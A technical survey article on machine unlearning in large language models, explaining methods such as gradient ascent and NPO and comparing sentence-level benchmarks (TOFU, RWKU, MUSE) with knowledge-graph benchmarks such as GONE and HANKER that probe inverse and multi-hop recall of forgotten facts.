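# Testing whether language models have forgotten a fact: knowledge-graph benchmarks and sentence-level tests

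## Unlearning, sentence-level tests and knowledge graphs

Machine unlearning attempts to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some part of its training data. A large language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well, and along the way it picks up facts, names and sometimes whole passages. Engineers can't delete a fact like a row in a database, because it isn't stored in a single place in the model. Instead, they usually change the parameters by training the model further, then question it to find out whether the change worked. The result depends heavily on which questions they ask, because a model may stop stating a fact but still hold other facts from which anyone could work it out.

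*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for wanting a model to forget. Models can output private details such as social security numbers, reproduce copyrighted novels, and help someone get past a bottleneck in making a biological weapon. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act also give people a right to have their data deleted. On copyright, *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI over unauthorised use of the newspaper's data.

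The ideal remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning. It divides the training data into a forget set, which is removed, and a retain set, which is kept. The model trained on the retain set alone is the standard that cheaper methods try to match. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, and requests can't always be handled together. If two people ask 31 days apart and the law allows 30 days for each request, the operator has to unlearn twice.

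The standard concerns documents, but removing every document that states a fact may leave enough information in the others to deduce it. A model retrained without the documents that state the fact would count as perfectly unlearned, even if someone could still get the fact from it by asking enough questions.

### The methods

Write π_old(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives to answer y after question x, and π_new(y|x) for the same probability in the model under treatment. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log π_new(y|x), which makes the right answer likelier. Gradient ascent turns this round and raises the loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

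L_GA = log π_new(y|x), averaged over the forget set.

As the probability of the answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model has already lost. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

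L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π_new(y|x)/π_old(y|x))), again averaged over the forget set,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. With r for the ratio π_new/π_old, the loss for one answer equals (2/β) log(1 + r^β). It starts at (2/β) log 2, since r is 1 before any unlearning, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. So there is a floor. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), a factor that begins at 1 and fades as the model forgets. The brake can be a gentle one. At β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues use, an answer whose probability has dropped to a millionth of its old value still receives about 40% of the full push. As β goes to zero the factor stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

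NPO seems to trade some strength for its added stability. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent and finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more forcefully.

The other methods that appear in later comparisons need only a line each:

- Gradient ascent with a retain term, also known as gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that training lowers L(retain) − L(forget).
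- SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher and trains a copy to disagree with it on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere.
- The task-vector method first trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model.
- In-context unlearning leaves the parameters alone and places an instruction before each question, telling the model that it does not know the answer and should refuse.
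- Knowledge editing rewrites individual associations in the parameters. As Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, describe the two editors they test, AlphaEdit makes a small update with a penalty on changes to other knowledge, and WISE blends the parameters of the original and an edited model.

In-context unlearning may not belong on this list, because anyone who can remove the instruction gets the knowledge back. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how a model that has lost no knowledge scores on a test.

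### TOFU, RWKU and MUSE

Three benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for testing these methods. All three are largely sentence-level tests, which treat each fact as a separate text or question-answer pair and don't record how it connects to other facts.

Maini and colleagues avoided the heavy computation of retraining by inventing the facts. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs (fine-tuning is a short extra round of training). The task is then to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts occur nowhere else, fine-tuning a model only on the remaining authors produces a true retrained reference with little computation. The probes are direct questions, such as what genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in.

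One of the scores, ROUGE-L, appears in nearly every benchmark here. It takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. The reference answer about Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. If the unlearned model gives the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction", eight of the ten words match, so a wrong answer scores 0.8. The correct answer "historical fiction" scores only 0.2. One-word reference answers avoid most of this problem. An answer about the capital of France scores 1 if it contains "Paris" and 0 if it does not, although "London or Paris" also scores 1. Some benchmarks therefore use an F1 version, which takes the harmonic mean of this recall score and the share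 of the model's words that match the reference. It gives "London or Paris" 0.5.

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still score above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the questions about invented authors before it was trained on any text about them, and 0.98 after fine-tuning.

Maini and colleagues supplement word overlap with a truth ratio, which divides the average probability that the model gives to five false answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, adjusted for length. This catches a model that no longer produces the true answer but still gives it a higher probability than the false ones. A statistical test then compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that an observer can tell the two models apart. None of their four baseline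 methods scored above 0.05 on the smallest task, forgetting two authors, and on the larger tasks the models that forgot well became unusable. Within half a year, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest task.

Experiments with invented authors are clean, but the model learns about each author from a single small source. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 200 very famous real people, whom models have learned about from countless pages of pre-training text. Nobody could list all those pages, so the unlearning method receives only the person's name and the original model, which writes the texts for the method to train on. This is closer to a real request, but no retrained reference exists, so the scores can only be compared with the model's own scores before unlearning.

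RWKU has 13,131 probes for what the model should forget: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial probes. The adversarial probes come in nine types, including role play, multiple choice, questions in other languages, and reverse queries, which give a description of the person and require the name. Another 11,379 probes test locality, meaning whether the model retains related knowledge. A model made to forget Stephen King, for example, should be unable to answer who wrote *The Shining* but still able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. RWKU scores both groups of probes by ROUGE-L recall, given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

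On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, applying NPO to all parameters lowered the question score from 76.4 to 21.0 and the score on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 72.6. In-context unlearning, which changes no parameters, lowered the question score to 1.9 and the neighbouring-fact score to 55.7. Rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply that it does not know, gave the most telling result. It lowered the question score to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had evidently learned to decline questions while keeping most of the knowledge, which a benchmark with only questions would not have shown.

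Lee and colleagues use whole documents as the forget set, with BBC news articles in one half of MUSE and the Harry Potter books in the other. Two tests check whether the model has forgotten them. In the verbatim test, the model continues a passage from its opening, and the result is scored by ROUGE-L F1 against the true continuation. In the knowledge test, it answers questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text, such as what position a member of parliament has taken up. Similar questions about the retain set (other news articles, or fan-written encyclopedia pages on Harry Potter) measure damage to knowledge the model should keep. The remaining criteria cover large forget sets, repeated unlearning requests and privacy leakage.

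The leakage score relies on the fact that a model tends to predict text from its training data unusually well, so an outsider can guess from the loss whether a document was in the data. Lee and colleagues measure how well such guesses separate the forget set from fresh documents, then calculate the relative difference between that figure and the same figure for a retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a negative score means that the forgotten text is still too easy to predict. A positive score means that the method overshot and made the text abnormally hard to predict, which also leaves a trace. Most of the eight methods they tried reduced verbatim and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage.

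All three benchmarks remain in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RWKU to masked diffusion models, a newer kind of text generator. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten of the people in RWKU together, then retrains on half of the passages to see whether the knowledge returns. On the news half of MUSE, *GROM* (2026) reports leakage of −3.80 for its own method and values above 100 for NPO and gradient difference, a large overshoot. Small differences in this score are less trustworthy because, as *EvoMU* (2026) warns, the results of the underlying guessing test can vary widely with the choice of documents.

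Li and colleagues cite 2025 work which found that many unlearning methods, when used to make a model forget a person, remove little beyond the specific examples in the forget set. Wei, Niu and colleagues object in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) that TOFU, MUSE and RWKU generally treat facts as independent of one another. Dahal and colleagues make a similar criticism of TOFU and RWKU.

The objection applies more to TOFU and MUSE than to RWKU. RWKU already includes reverse queries, in which the model must name a person from facts about them, although Dahal and colleagues describe GONE, their graph-based benchmark, as the only one to test inverse relations on real-world knowledge. Jin and colleagues also found RWKU's neighbouring entities by following the hyperlinks on each person's Wikipedia page. These links form a kind of network, so RWKU differs from graph-based tests in degree. A hyperlink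 shows that two things are connected but not how, so a fact can't be deduced from it.

### Facts as a graph

A knowledge graph supplies the missing labels. It writes each fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (France, capital, Paris). A set of triples forms a network in which each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled arrow from head to tail.

One step along an arrow is a hop, and several hops in a row make a path. For example, the relation "based on" leads from the film *The Shining* to the novel, "author" leads from the novel to Stephen King, and "place of birth" leads from King to Portland, Maine. Where the author of the book behind the film was born is therefore a three-hop question, and a model that has truly forgotten who wrote the novel should have trouble answering it. The entities within k hops of a node form its k-hop neighbourhood. A tester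 can use the graph to list the paths through a target fact systematically and to identify neighbouring facts that do not depend on it.

The triples come from public collections. Wikidata is a free, collaboratively edited database of encyclopedic facts, and many of its relations, such as the capital of a country or the director of a film, have a single right answer or close to it. ConceptNet holds everyday associations, such as what a thing is used for, where people find it, and what it is part of. Dahal and colleagues use both, but they compute their strict inverse and multi-hop scores only on Wikidata, because a ConceptNet relation often has several valid answers. For example, many things are useful for cutting. Wei and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on YAGO3-10, which is part of YAGO, another large collection of encyclopedic facts.

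These graphs describe the world, and a given model will have learned only some of the facts in them. A tester therefore uses the graph to choose questions, and has to query the model to find out which facts it has learned. The graph matters most for deep unlearning, where the target fact must no longer follow from anything the model retains. Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with Mount Fuji.

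An unlearned model may pass a test that asks directly whether Mount Fuji is a volcano, because it no longer outputs that fact. But it may still output that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, and anyone can infer the forgotten fact from those two.

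## How a graph turns one fact into many test questions

Suppose a model has to forget who directed the 1980 film *The Shining*. The target fact is the triple (*The Shining*, director, Stanley Kubrick). A tester who has only a sentence stating this fact can ask who directed the film and rephrase the question. With the surrounding graph, the tester can also follow the link from Kubrick back to the film, continue from Kubrick to another fact about him, find facts that would reveal the director, and choose facts about the film that the model should still know.

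| Type | Question | Answer before unlearning | After successful unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who directed *The Shining*? | Stanley Kubrick | Model can't answer |
| Reworded | Which filmmaker made the 1980 film *The Shining*? | Stanley Kubrick | Model can't answer |
| Inverse | Which 1980 horror film did Stanley Kubrick direct? | *The Shining* | Model can't answer |
| Chain, two hops | Of which country was the director of *The Shining* a citizen? | United States | Model can't answer |
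| Chain, three hops | What is the capital of that director's country? | Washington, D.C. | Model can't answer |
| Deduction | Who directed *Barry Lyndon*? Which film did the director of *Barry Lyndon* make next? | Stanley Kubrick; *The Shining* | Model has lost at least one of the two |
| Neighbour | Who was director of photography on *The Shining*? | John Alcott | Model still answers correctly |

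Testers can also write most of these as fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "The director of *The Shining* is ____".

A correct answer counts as a leak only if the model needed the target fact to reach it, which can be hard to guarantee. Many well-known English-language films have American directors, so a model might guess "the United States" without knowing who directed this one. Dahal and colleagues give an example of a multi-hop question that has a related problem. The target fact is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, and the question is which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize. A model that had completely forgotten the prize could still name Einstein, because relativity is enough to identify him.

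*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines facts using six structures borrowed from logic, including the chain. Three of them start from two triples in which the tail of one is the head of the other: the ordinary chain, applying a general rule to a case, and denying a premise because its consequence is false. An alias question replaces the head with another name, for example by asking who directed *El resplandor*, the Spanish title of *The Shining*. An intersection question joins triples that share a relation and a tail, which could give "Who directed both *The Shining* and *Barry Lyndon*?" When a relation has several tails, as with a film by three directors, an elimination question can rule out two of them and ask for the third.

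They measure forgetting as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it, so 100% means that the model no longer answers any question correctly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task-vector method scored 59.0% on single-fact questions, 63.5% on chains and only 27.6% on denial questions. Gradient ascent scored 88.6% on denial questions and 33.3% on elimination. A tester who used a single structure could therefore overrate or underrate a method. The reason the scores differ is less clear. The formula makes no allowance for guessing, so a structure with few plausible answers will look resistant to forgetting. The intersection question about two Kubrick films has the same weakness as the one about Einstein, since a model can answer it from *Barry Lyndon* alone.

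### Forward and backward

Chain questions and deduction tests are easy to confuse because both involve several facts. Here, t is the target fact, s is any other fact, and c is a consequence.

- Chain question: t and s together imply c, and the tester asks for c.
- Deduction test: s₁ and s₂ together imply t, and the tester checks whether the model still knows s₁ and s₂.

A chain question uses the target fact as a step toward something that follows from it, while a deduction test works backward from the target to the facts that support it.

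Forward and backward tests can give opposite results for the same model. A model might lose every trace of who directed *The Shining* but still know who directed *Barry Lyndon* and which film that director made next. If it doesn't combine those two facts itself, it will fail the chain questions, as it should, but anyone who extracts both facts can still work out who directed *The Shining*. A model can pass the forward test by losing only the target fact, but it must also lose a supporting fact to pass the backward test, even though nobody asked it to forget that fact and somebody may want it to keep it. The tests overlap when the model reasons well, because it could deduce the director from the remaining facts and then answer the chain question. The tester couldn't tell from the answer whether the model had remembered who the director was or deduced it.

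The literature uses "deep unlearning" for both. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced the term for the backward case in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their example is the invented fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, which follows from the facts that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Dahal and colleagues say that GONE evaluates deep unlearning too, but they mean forward chains, such as film to director to country. Qian and colleagues describe Wu's use of the term correctly, but their benchmark comparison lists both works as having a "single type" of multi-hop reasoning, which hides the difference.

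Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the two directions in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, which introduced an unlearning method called DUMIC. They associate the forward direction with multi-hop knowledge editing, where engineers change a fact and check whether its consequences change as well. They write that deep unlearning goes from effect to cause, because it looks for the premises that someone could use to reconstruct the target fact. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, those premises are that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of each.

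*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already applied forward tests to unlearning, and found that existing methods failed to remove multi-hop knowledge completely when they unlearned one of the intermediate hops. Unlearning has to be scored differently from editing because it doesn't give the chain question a new correct answer, so the tester can only check whether the model still gives the old one.

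The choice of direction also affects which methods look good. Dahal and colleagues' unlearning method, NEDS, trains the model to keep ten facts closely related to each target. This protects the neighbourhood from damage, which counts in its favour in a forward test, but it might also protect the premises from which someone can deduce the target, which would count against it in a backward test.

### The construction of GONE

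Dahal and Xiong outlined the plan for GONE in a 2025 workshop abstract, *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* They proposed testing models with single-fact, reworded and multi-hop questions built from Wikidata and ConceptNet triples, and also testing the consistency of the graph. The finished benchmark of March 2026 added inverse questions.

Dahal and colleagues begin by sampling target triples. They take seven relations from Wikidata (capital, performer, headquarters location, director, citizenship, producer, and place of education) and five everyday ones from ConceptNet, such as "used for" and "part of". An entity needs at least 12 sitelinks, which are links from its Wikidata entry to pages on Wikipedia's language editions and sister sites. This threshold favours entities that a model has probably seen often in training, so GONE provides little evidence about obscure people, who may be the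 most likely to request deletion.

They collect the part of the graph within three hops of each target and look for chains that match one of 16 patterns, eight with two hops and eight with three. The pattern for the Kubrick example runs from film to director to country of citizenship, and a longer version continues to the capital. Every pattern ends in a country, a capital city or a language, so the answers are easy to score but also relatively easy to guess.

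At least one pattern uses none of the seven relations that Dahal and colleagues list as targets. It goes from a film to its country of origin and then to that country's language. If the model has to forget the film's director, a correct answer to such a question isn't a leak, because the question doesn't involve the director. Dahal and colleagues don't report how many questions each pattern produced, so it is unclear how much this affects the multi-hop scores.

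DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, then writes the questions. Each question type has its own prompt, which includes the required answer, a word limit (20 words for a direct question, 28 for a three-hop one) and an instruction to keep the answer out of the question. The plan is for each target to have eight probes written as questions and eight as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

Inverse questions cause the most difficulty. Dahal and colleagues point out that the inverse of "capital of" has a single answer, since Paris is the capital of only one country. The inverses of their other six Wikidata relations mostly have more than one. Kubrick directed more than a dozen films, and a country has many thousands of citizens. The question writer may therefore describe the head entity to single it out. If a question asks which horror film about the caretaker of an isolated hotel Kubrick directed, a model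 that no longer connects him with the film could still answer from the plot.

One filter then removes ambiguous questions and any that contain their own answer. A second keeps only questions that the models answer correctly before unlearning, because unlearning can't remove a fact that a model never learned. Such a check also matters because, according to Wei and colleagues, a tester may overestimate how well unlearning worked if the model had only partly learned the facts in the forget set. The filters leave 1,866 probes.

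| Probe type | Planned per target, in each format | Questions | Fill-in-the-blank sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 180 | 144 |
| Reworded | 2 | 305 | 263 |
| Inverse | 1 | 110 | 102 |
| Two-hop | 2 | 254 | 134 |
| Three-hop | 1 | 63 | 59 |
| Retain (facts that should survive) | 1 | 122 | 130 |

The finished set has about a third as many three-hop questions as direct ones, though the plan was for equal numbers. The remaining chains are presumably the easier ones. The filter for known facts also doesn't seem to have worked equally well for both models, since Mistral-7B scored only about 0.42 on the multi-hop questions before any unlearning.

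Dahal and colleagues train the model only on the direct questions during unlearning and keep the reworded, inverse and chain questions for the test. This is probably the most useful feature of the design. If the model had also trained on the chain questions, a low score on them might show only that the method had suppressed those particular sentences. Because it has not, a low score suggests that the effect has spread from the direct question to other uses of the fact, although general damage to the model could also lower the score.

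Dahal and colleagues leave ConceptNet out of the multi-hop scores because its facts are ambiguous, and chaining them would multiply the ambiguity. If an object has five plausible uses and each use leads to five more concepts, a two-hop question has up to 25 defensible answers, but the benchmark would accept only one. They use the ConceptNet facts only in a separate comparison of how well methods remove everyday knowledge.

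### Other sources for the graph

A public graph saves the work of collecting facts, but it may not reliably show which facts follow from others. Wu and colleagues considered using one and decided against it. In existing collections, they found cases where country A was listed as a neighbour of country B but B was not listed as a neighbour of A. They also had trouble finding the right prompt to test whether a model knew a fact, so known facts could look unknown. These problems left few examples in which one fact followed from others, so they invented a family and taught it to the models by fine-tuning. PISTOL, another benchmark from 2024, also teaches invented graphs by fine-tuning, and varies how densely the facts connect. An invented graph gives the tester a complete list of the facts and links, but the model knows them from only one small source, a drawback shared with TOFU's invented authors.

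Another option is to find supporting facts by asking the model. Wang and colleagues ask it for facts about an entity and collect the names in its reply. They add names missing from the reply that they can decode from the model's intermediate layers, the stages of computation between question and answer. They then ask the model what relation connects the entity to each name, and continue outward from those names. Across 100 targets, the decoded names raised the number of verified supporting paths from 828 to 1,376 on Gemma4-31B and from 2,218 to 2,618 on Qwen3.5-27B. The resulting graph reflects the model's own version of the facts, but the search can still miss paths. On Gemma, it found none for 7 of the targets, though each had at least one.

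For evaluation, Wang and colleagues combine the model's knowledge with text from the Harry Potter novels. One language model extracts entities and relations chapter by chapter, and another checks for omissions. They merge aliases, so that Lily Evans and Lily Potter become one node, and add relations that the text leaves implicit. They then turn each triple into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "Unknown" option, and keep the triple only if the model under test picks the right answer with enough confidence. They keep a path that supports a target only if every triple on it passes this test. This partly addresses both of Wu's complaints, though the reference graph now depends on the accuracy of the models that extracted it.

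### HANKER and LUCID

The most extensive use of a graph extracted from text is an audit of MUSE, the benchmark built on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) calls the audit system HANKER. The AAAI conference version, *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), renames it LUCID and adds an analysis of how much of the text MUSE's own questions cover.

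The system first works out which pronouns and names refer to the same entity. A model called REBEL, trained to extract relations from text, then turns the forget set and the retain set into two separate graphs. Call their sets of triples F and R. The audit covers

F \ (F ∩ R),

that is, the facts in the forget set that don't also appear in the retain set. A model retrained on the retain set alone would have learned the shared facts, so the tester has no reason to count them as failures. This step shrank the News graph from 24,763 facts to 16,912 and the Books graph from 41,123 to 27,254, about a third in each case. Finally, DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining triple together with its source passage and writes up to five questions. The result is 69,609 questions for News and 111,855 for Books.

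MUSE tests knowledge of each forget set with only 100 questions. Jiang and colleagues count a fact as covered if both its entities match those in a MUSE question, which can overstate coverage because the question may concern a different relation between them. Even so, MUSE covers only 0.78% of the facts in the original News graph and 7.11% in Books, the Harry Potter half. Once they delete the shared facts, the number of covered facts in Books drops from 2,922 to 473. By this rough measure, most of what MUSE tests in Books is knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove.

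They then ran both sets of questions on LLaMA2-7B models before and after unlearning. The table counts answers that contain every word of the reference answer in order (a ROUGE recall of 1). The KL term penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions on the retain set.

| Method | News, MUSE's questions | News, graph-based audit | Books, MUSE's questions | Books, graph-based audit |
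|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 33 | 4,688 | 25 | 4,729 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 18 | 3,702 | 6 | 3,490 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 27 | 4,454 | 0 | 1,435 |
| NPO with KL term | 19 | 3,780 | 4 | 3,447 |
| Task vector | 33 | 4,853 | 25 | 4,700 |

The number of questions that the untreated model answered correctly rose from 33 to 4,688, but Jiang and colleagues had asked almost 700 times as many questions. The share it answered correctly fell from 33% to about 7%, so it is misleading to describe the rise as a 142-fold increase in detection power, as they do.

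The change within each column is more informative. On MUSE's questions about the books, gradient ascent with the KL term seems to remove 76% of the correct answers, but on the larger audit it removes 26%. For News the figures are 45% and 21%. NPO with retain-set training leaves no correct answers on MUSE's Books questions, but the audit finds 1,435. It finds 18,094 under a looser criterion, in which another model judges whether an answer agrees in meaning with the reference. The smaller test therefore overstated how much these methods had removed. On the audit, NPO with retain-set training still removed far more from the books than any other method.

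Deleting the shared facts matters at least as much as adding questions. Without that step, the News audit would have had 126,224 questions. Deletion cut the number of questions by 45% and the number of correct answers by more than 71% for every method tested, so the models answered questions on shared facts correctly at least three times as often as the rest. Including those questions raised the average ROUGE score by 19.7% to 26.1%. A higher score means that the model has retained more, so including them must make unlearning look worse, although both versions of the paper say at one point that it makes unlearning look more effective than it is.

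In a manual check of 100 passages from each source, 76% of the News triples and 61% of the Books triples were accurate. The questions did better, with 91% and 84% judged relevant, probably because the question writer also saw the original passage. But the passage can also lead the writer to ask about something outside the triple. For example, the original prompt from Jiang and colleagues includes a triple linking Lent with the Greek Orthodox Church, and one of its two sample questions asks how long Lent lasts.

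Dahal and Xiong class HANKER among the benchmarks for "flat, sentence-level knowledge". This is largely fair, even though HANKER is built on a knowledge graph. The testers use the graph as a checklist of which facts to cover and which to leave out, then ask about the facts one at a time. Jiang and colleagues mention that their graphs could support questions across several links, but they don't write any.

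The same limitation affects the deletion step, which in the 2026 version requires an exact match between triples. If Harry Potter "attends" Hogwarts in the retain set but is a "student of" Hogwarts in the forget set, the fact stays in the audit. A fact also stays if the retain set only implies it through two other facts, even though a model retrained without the forget set might still infer it.

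## Reworded, reversed and chain questions that depend on the forgotten fact

Suppose engineers use NPO to make a model forget who directed *The Shining*. The forgetting loss trains the model only to give "Stanley Kubrick" a lower probability after the question about the director. It doesn't cover questions about which horror film Kubrick made or which country the film's director came from. The answers to those questions will change only if the model produces them with the same parameters, used in much the same way, and there are good reasons to think it often doesn't.

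### GONE's scores by question type

Because Dahal and colleagues train on the direct questions alone, the other question types in GONE measure how far the effect spreads. They define unlearning efficacy as

efficacy = 1 − average ROUGE-L recall.

It is 0 if every answer contains the full reference answer and 1 if the answers share no words with the references. Even an untreated model scores above 0, and by different amounts on different question types, so it helps to work out how much of the possible gain a method achieved:

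share = (after − before) / (1 − before).

On Llama-3-8B, NPO raised efficacy on direct questions from 0.074 to 0.635, a gain of 0.561 out of a possible 0.926, or a share of about 0.61. It raised efficacy on multi-hop questions from 0.112 to 0.406, a share of 0.33, and on inverse questions only from 0.096 to 0.209, a share of 0.13. The table gives this share for five methods. A negative share means the model answered better after unlearning than before.

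| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Inverse | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B, WISE | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, in-context unlearning | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
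| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, WISE | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B, in-context unlearning | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

Rewording matters little. The share on reworded questions is never more than 0.07 below the share on direct ones, so a method that suppresses the answer to one wording mostly suppresses it for other wordings too. Changing the format can matter more. In RWKU, rejection tuning stopped the model from answering questions but left it able to fill in most of the blanks. Reworded questions of the usual kind therefore add little to a direct test, and a good score on them is weak evidence of a good score on reversed or chain questions.

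After NPO, Mistral-7B has an efficacy of 0.992 on direct questions and 0.998 on multi-hop ones. But its multi-hop efficacy was already 0.582 before unlearning, because it got so many of those questions wrong. Judged by efficacy alone, Mistral before unlearning would seem to have forgotten more of its chains than Llama after NPO, which scored 0.406. NPO removed nearly all the multi-hop answers Mistral could still give, so the share removed is close to 1, but Mistral had fewer correct answers to lose. It isn't clear why NPO works so much better on Mistral. Dahal and colleagues remark that the model seems more malleable. They used the same learning rate for NPO on both models, so a larger step size doesn't explain the difference.

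Some of the numbers in GONE are also inconsistent. NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, scores 1.000 on both direct and multi-hop questions for Llama-3-8B in the main results. In a separate robustness test on the same model, the standard version of NEDS scores 0.062 on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-hop questions. The first score is slightly worse than the untreated model's 0.074 in the main results. Dahal and colleagues also report that average ROUGE-L recall over reworded, inverse and multi-hop questions fell by 0.18 under NPO and 0.52 under NEDS, but averaging the separate results would give drops of about 0.3 and 0.8. They explain neither difference. The broad pattern, that forgetting spreads easily to new wordings and unevenly to other kinds of questions, seems more reliable than any single score.

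### Reversed questions

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that language models that learn a fact from sentences running from A to B often fail to produce A when given B, a failure they named the reversal curse. A person who learns that Kubrick directed *The Shining*, by contrast, can usually name either one when given the other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds a condition that matters for writing inverse probes. The reversed question has to use the proper inverse relation, because swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid question. For example, "every novelist is a writer" doesn't imply "every writer is a novelist".

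*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of the reversal curse under simplifying assumptions. In the model it analyses, forward and reverse knowledge are stored in different blocks of a weight matrix. Training on the forward relation alone fills the forward block and leaves the reverse block at zero. The model therefore gives the right entity exactly the same score as the wrong ones when asked the reversed question.

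Later training methods largely fix the failure on reversed questions, but they may not do so by linking the two directions of a fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary training, where a model predicts the next word, with masked training, where it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They taught the models most facts in both directions and the rest only in the forward direction, then tested the rest in reverse. Ordinary training gave an accuracy near 0%. On facts about fictional celebrities, masked training raised it to 86.4% for BERT-Large, a small model that reads in both directions, and a related technique raised it to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. When the training never hid the first entity, so the model never had to predict it, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

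Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states and found that the state for a fact lay far from the state for its reverse. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish the change in state between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and some other fact, though which facts it confused with the reverse depended on the training method. They conclude that the models behave as if they had stored the fact and its reverse as two separate entries. They leave open whether a more complicated, nonlinear mapping connects the two, and the distance measurements come from only 20 facts.

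If facts from ordinary pre-training work the same way, the weak inverse scores in GONE are roughly what one should expect. A model that can name the film from the director has probably read sentences in both orders and stored the fact separately for each. Training on the question about the director would then target only one of the two. The clearest case is gradient ascent on Mistral-7B, where efficacy rose from 0.253 to 0.985 on direct questions but fell from 0.364 to 0.322 on inverse questions.

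The two-entry account doesn't explain every result. With Llama-3-8B, for example, WISE removed more on inverse questions than on direct ones. The inverse questions themselves may also partly explain the low scores on them, since a description of the head entity can give the answer away. No method scored above 0.73 on these questions, not even the instruction to refuse, which would make sense if some of them had little to do with the forgotten link.

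### Answering a chain without the middle link

A model can answer the two-hop question "What is the country of citizenship of the director of *The Shining*?" in two ways. It can work out "Stanley Kubrick" internally and use that to find "United States", or it can take a shortcut, using a learned association that directly links the film to the country. If it takes the shortcut, it may give the same answer even after forgetting who directed the film.

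Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show how a shortcut can arise even in a model that has never seen a two-hop question. They trained small models on invented facts of the form a → b and b → c, then tested them on a → c. The models failed until training also included the trivial task b → b, which teaches the model that b as an answer and b as a question are the same thing. With that task added, even a one-layer model succeeded, although one layer is too few to do the two steps in order.

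The one-layer model simply adds up scores. In terms of the film example, the score for "United States" is

score = (contribution of *The Shining*) + (contribution of "director") + (contribution of "citizenship").

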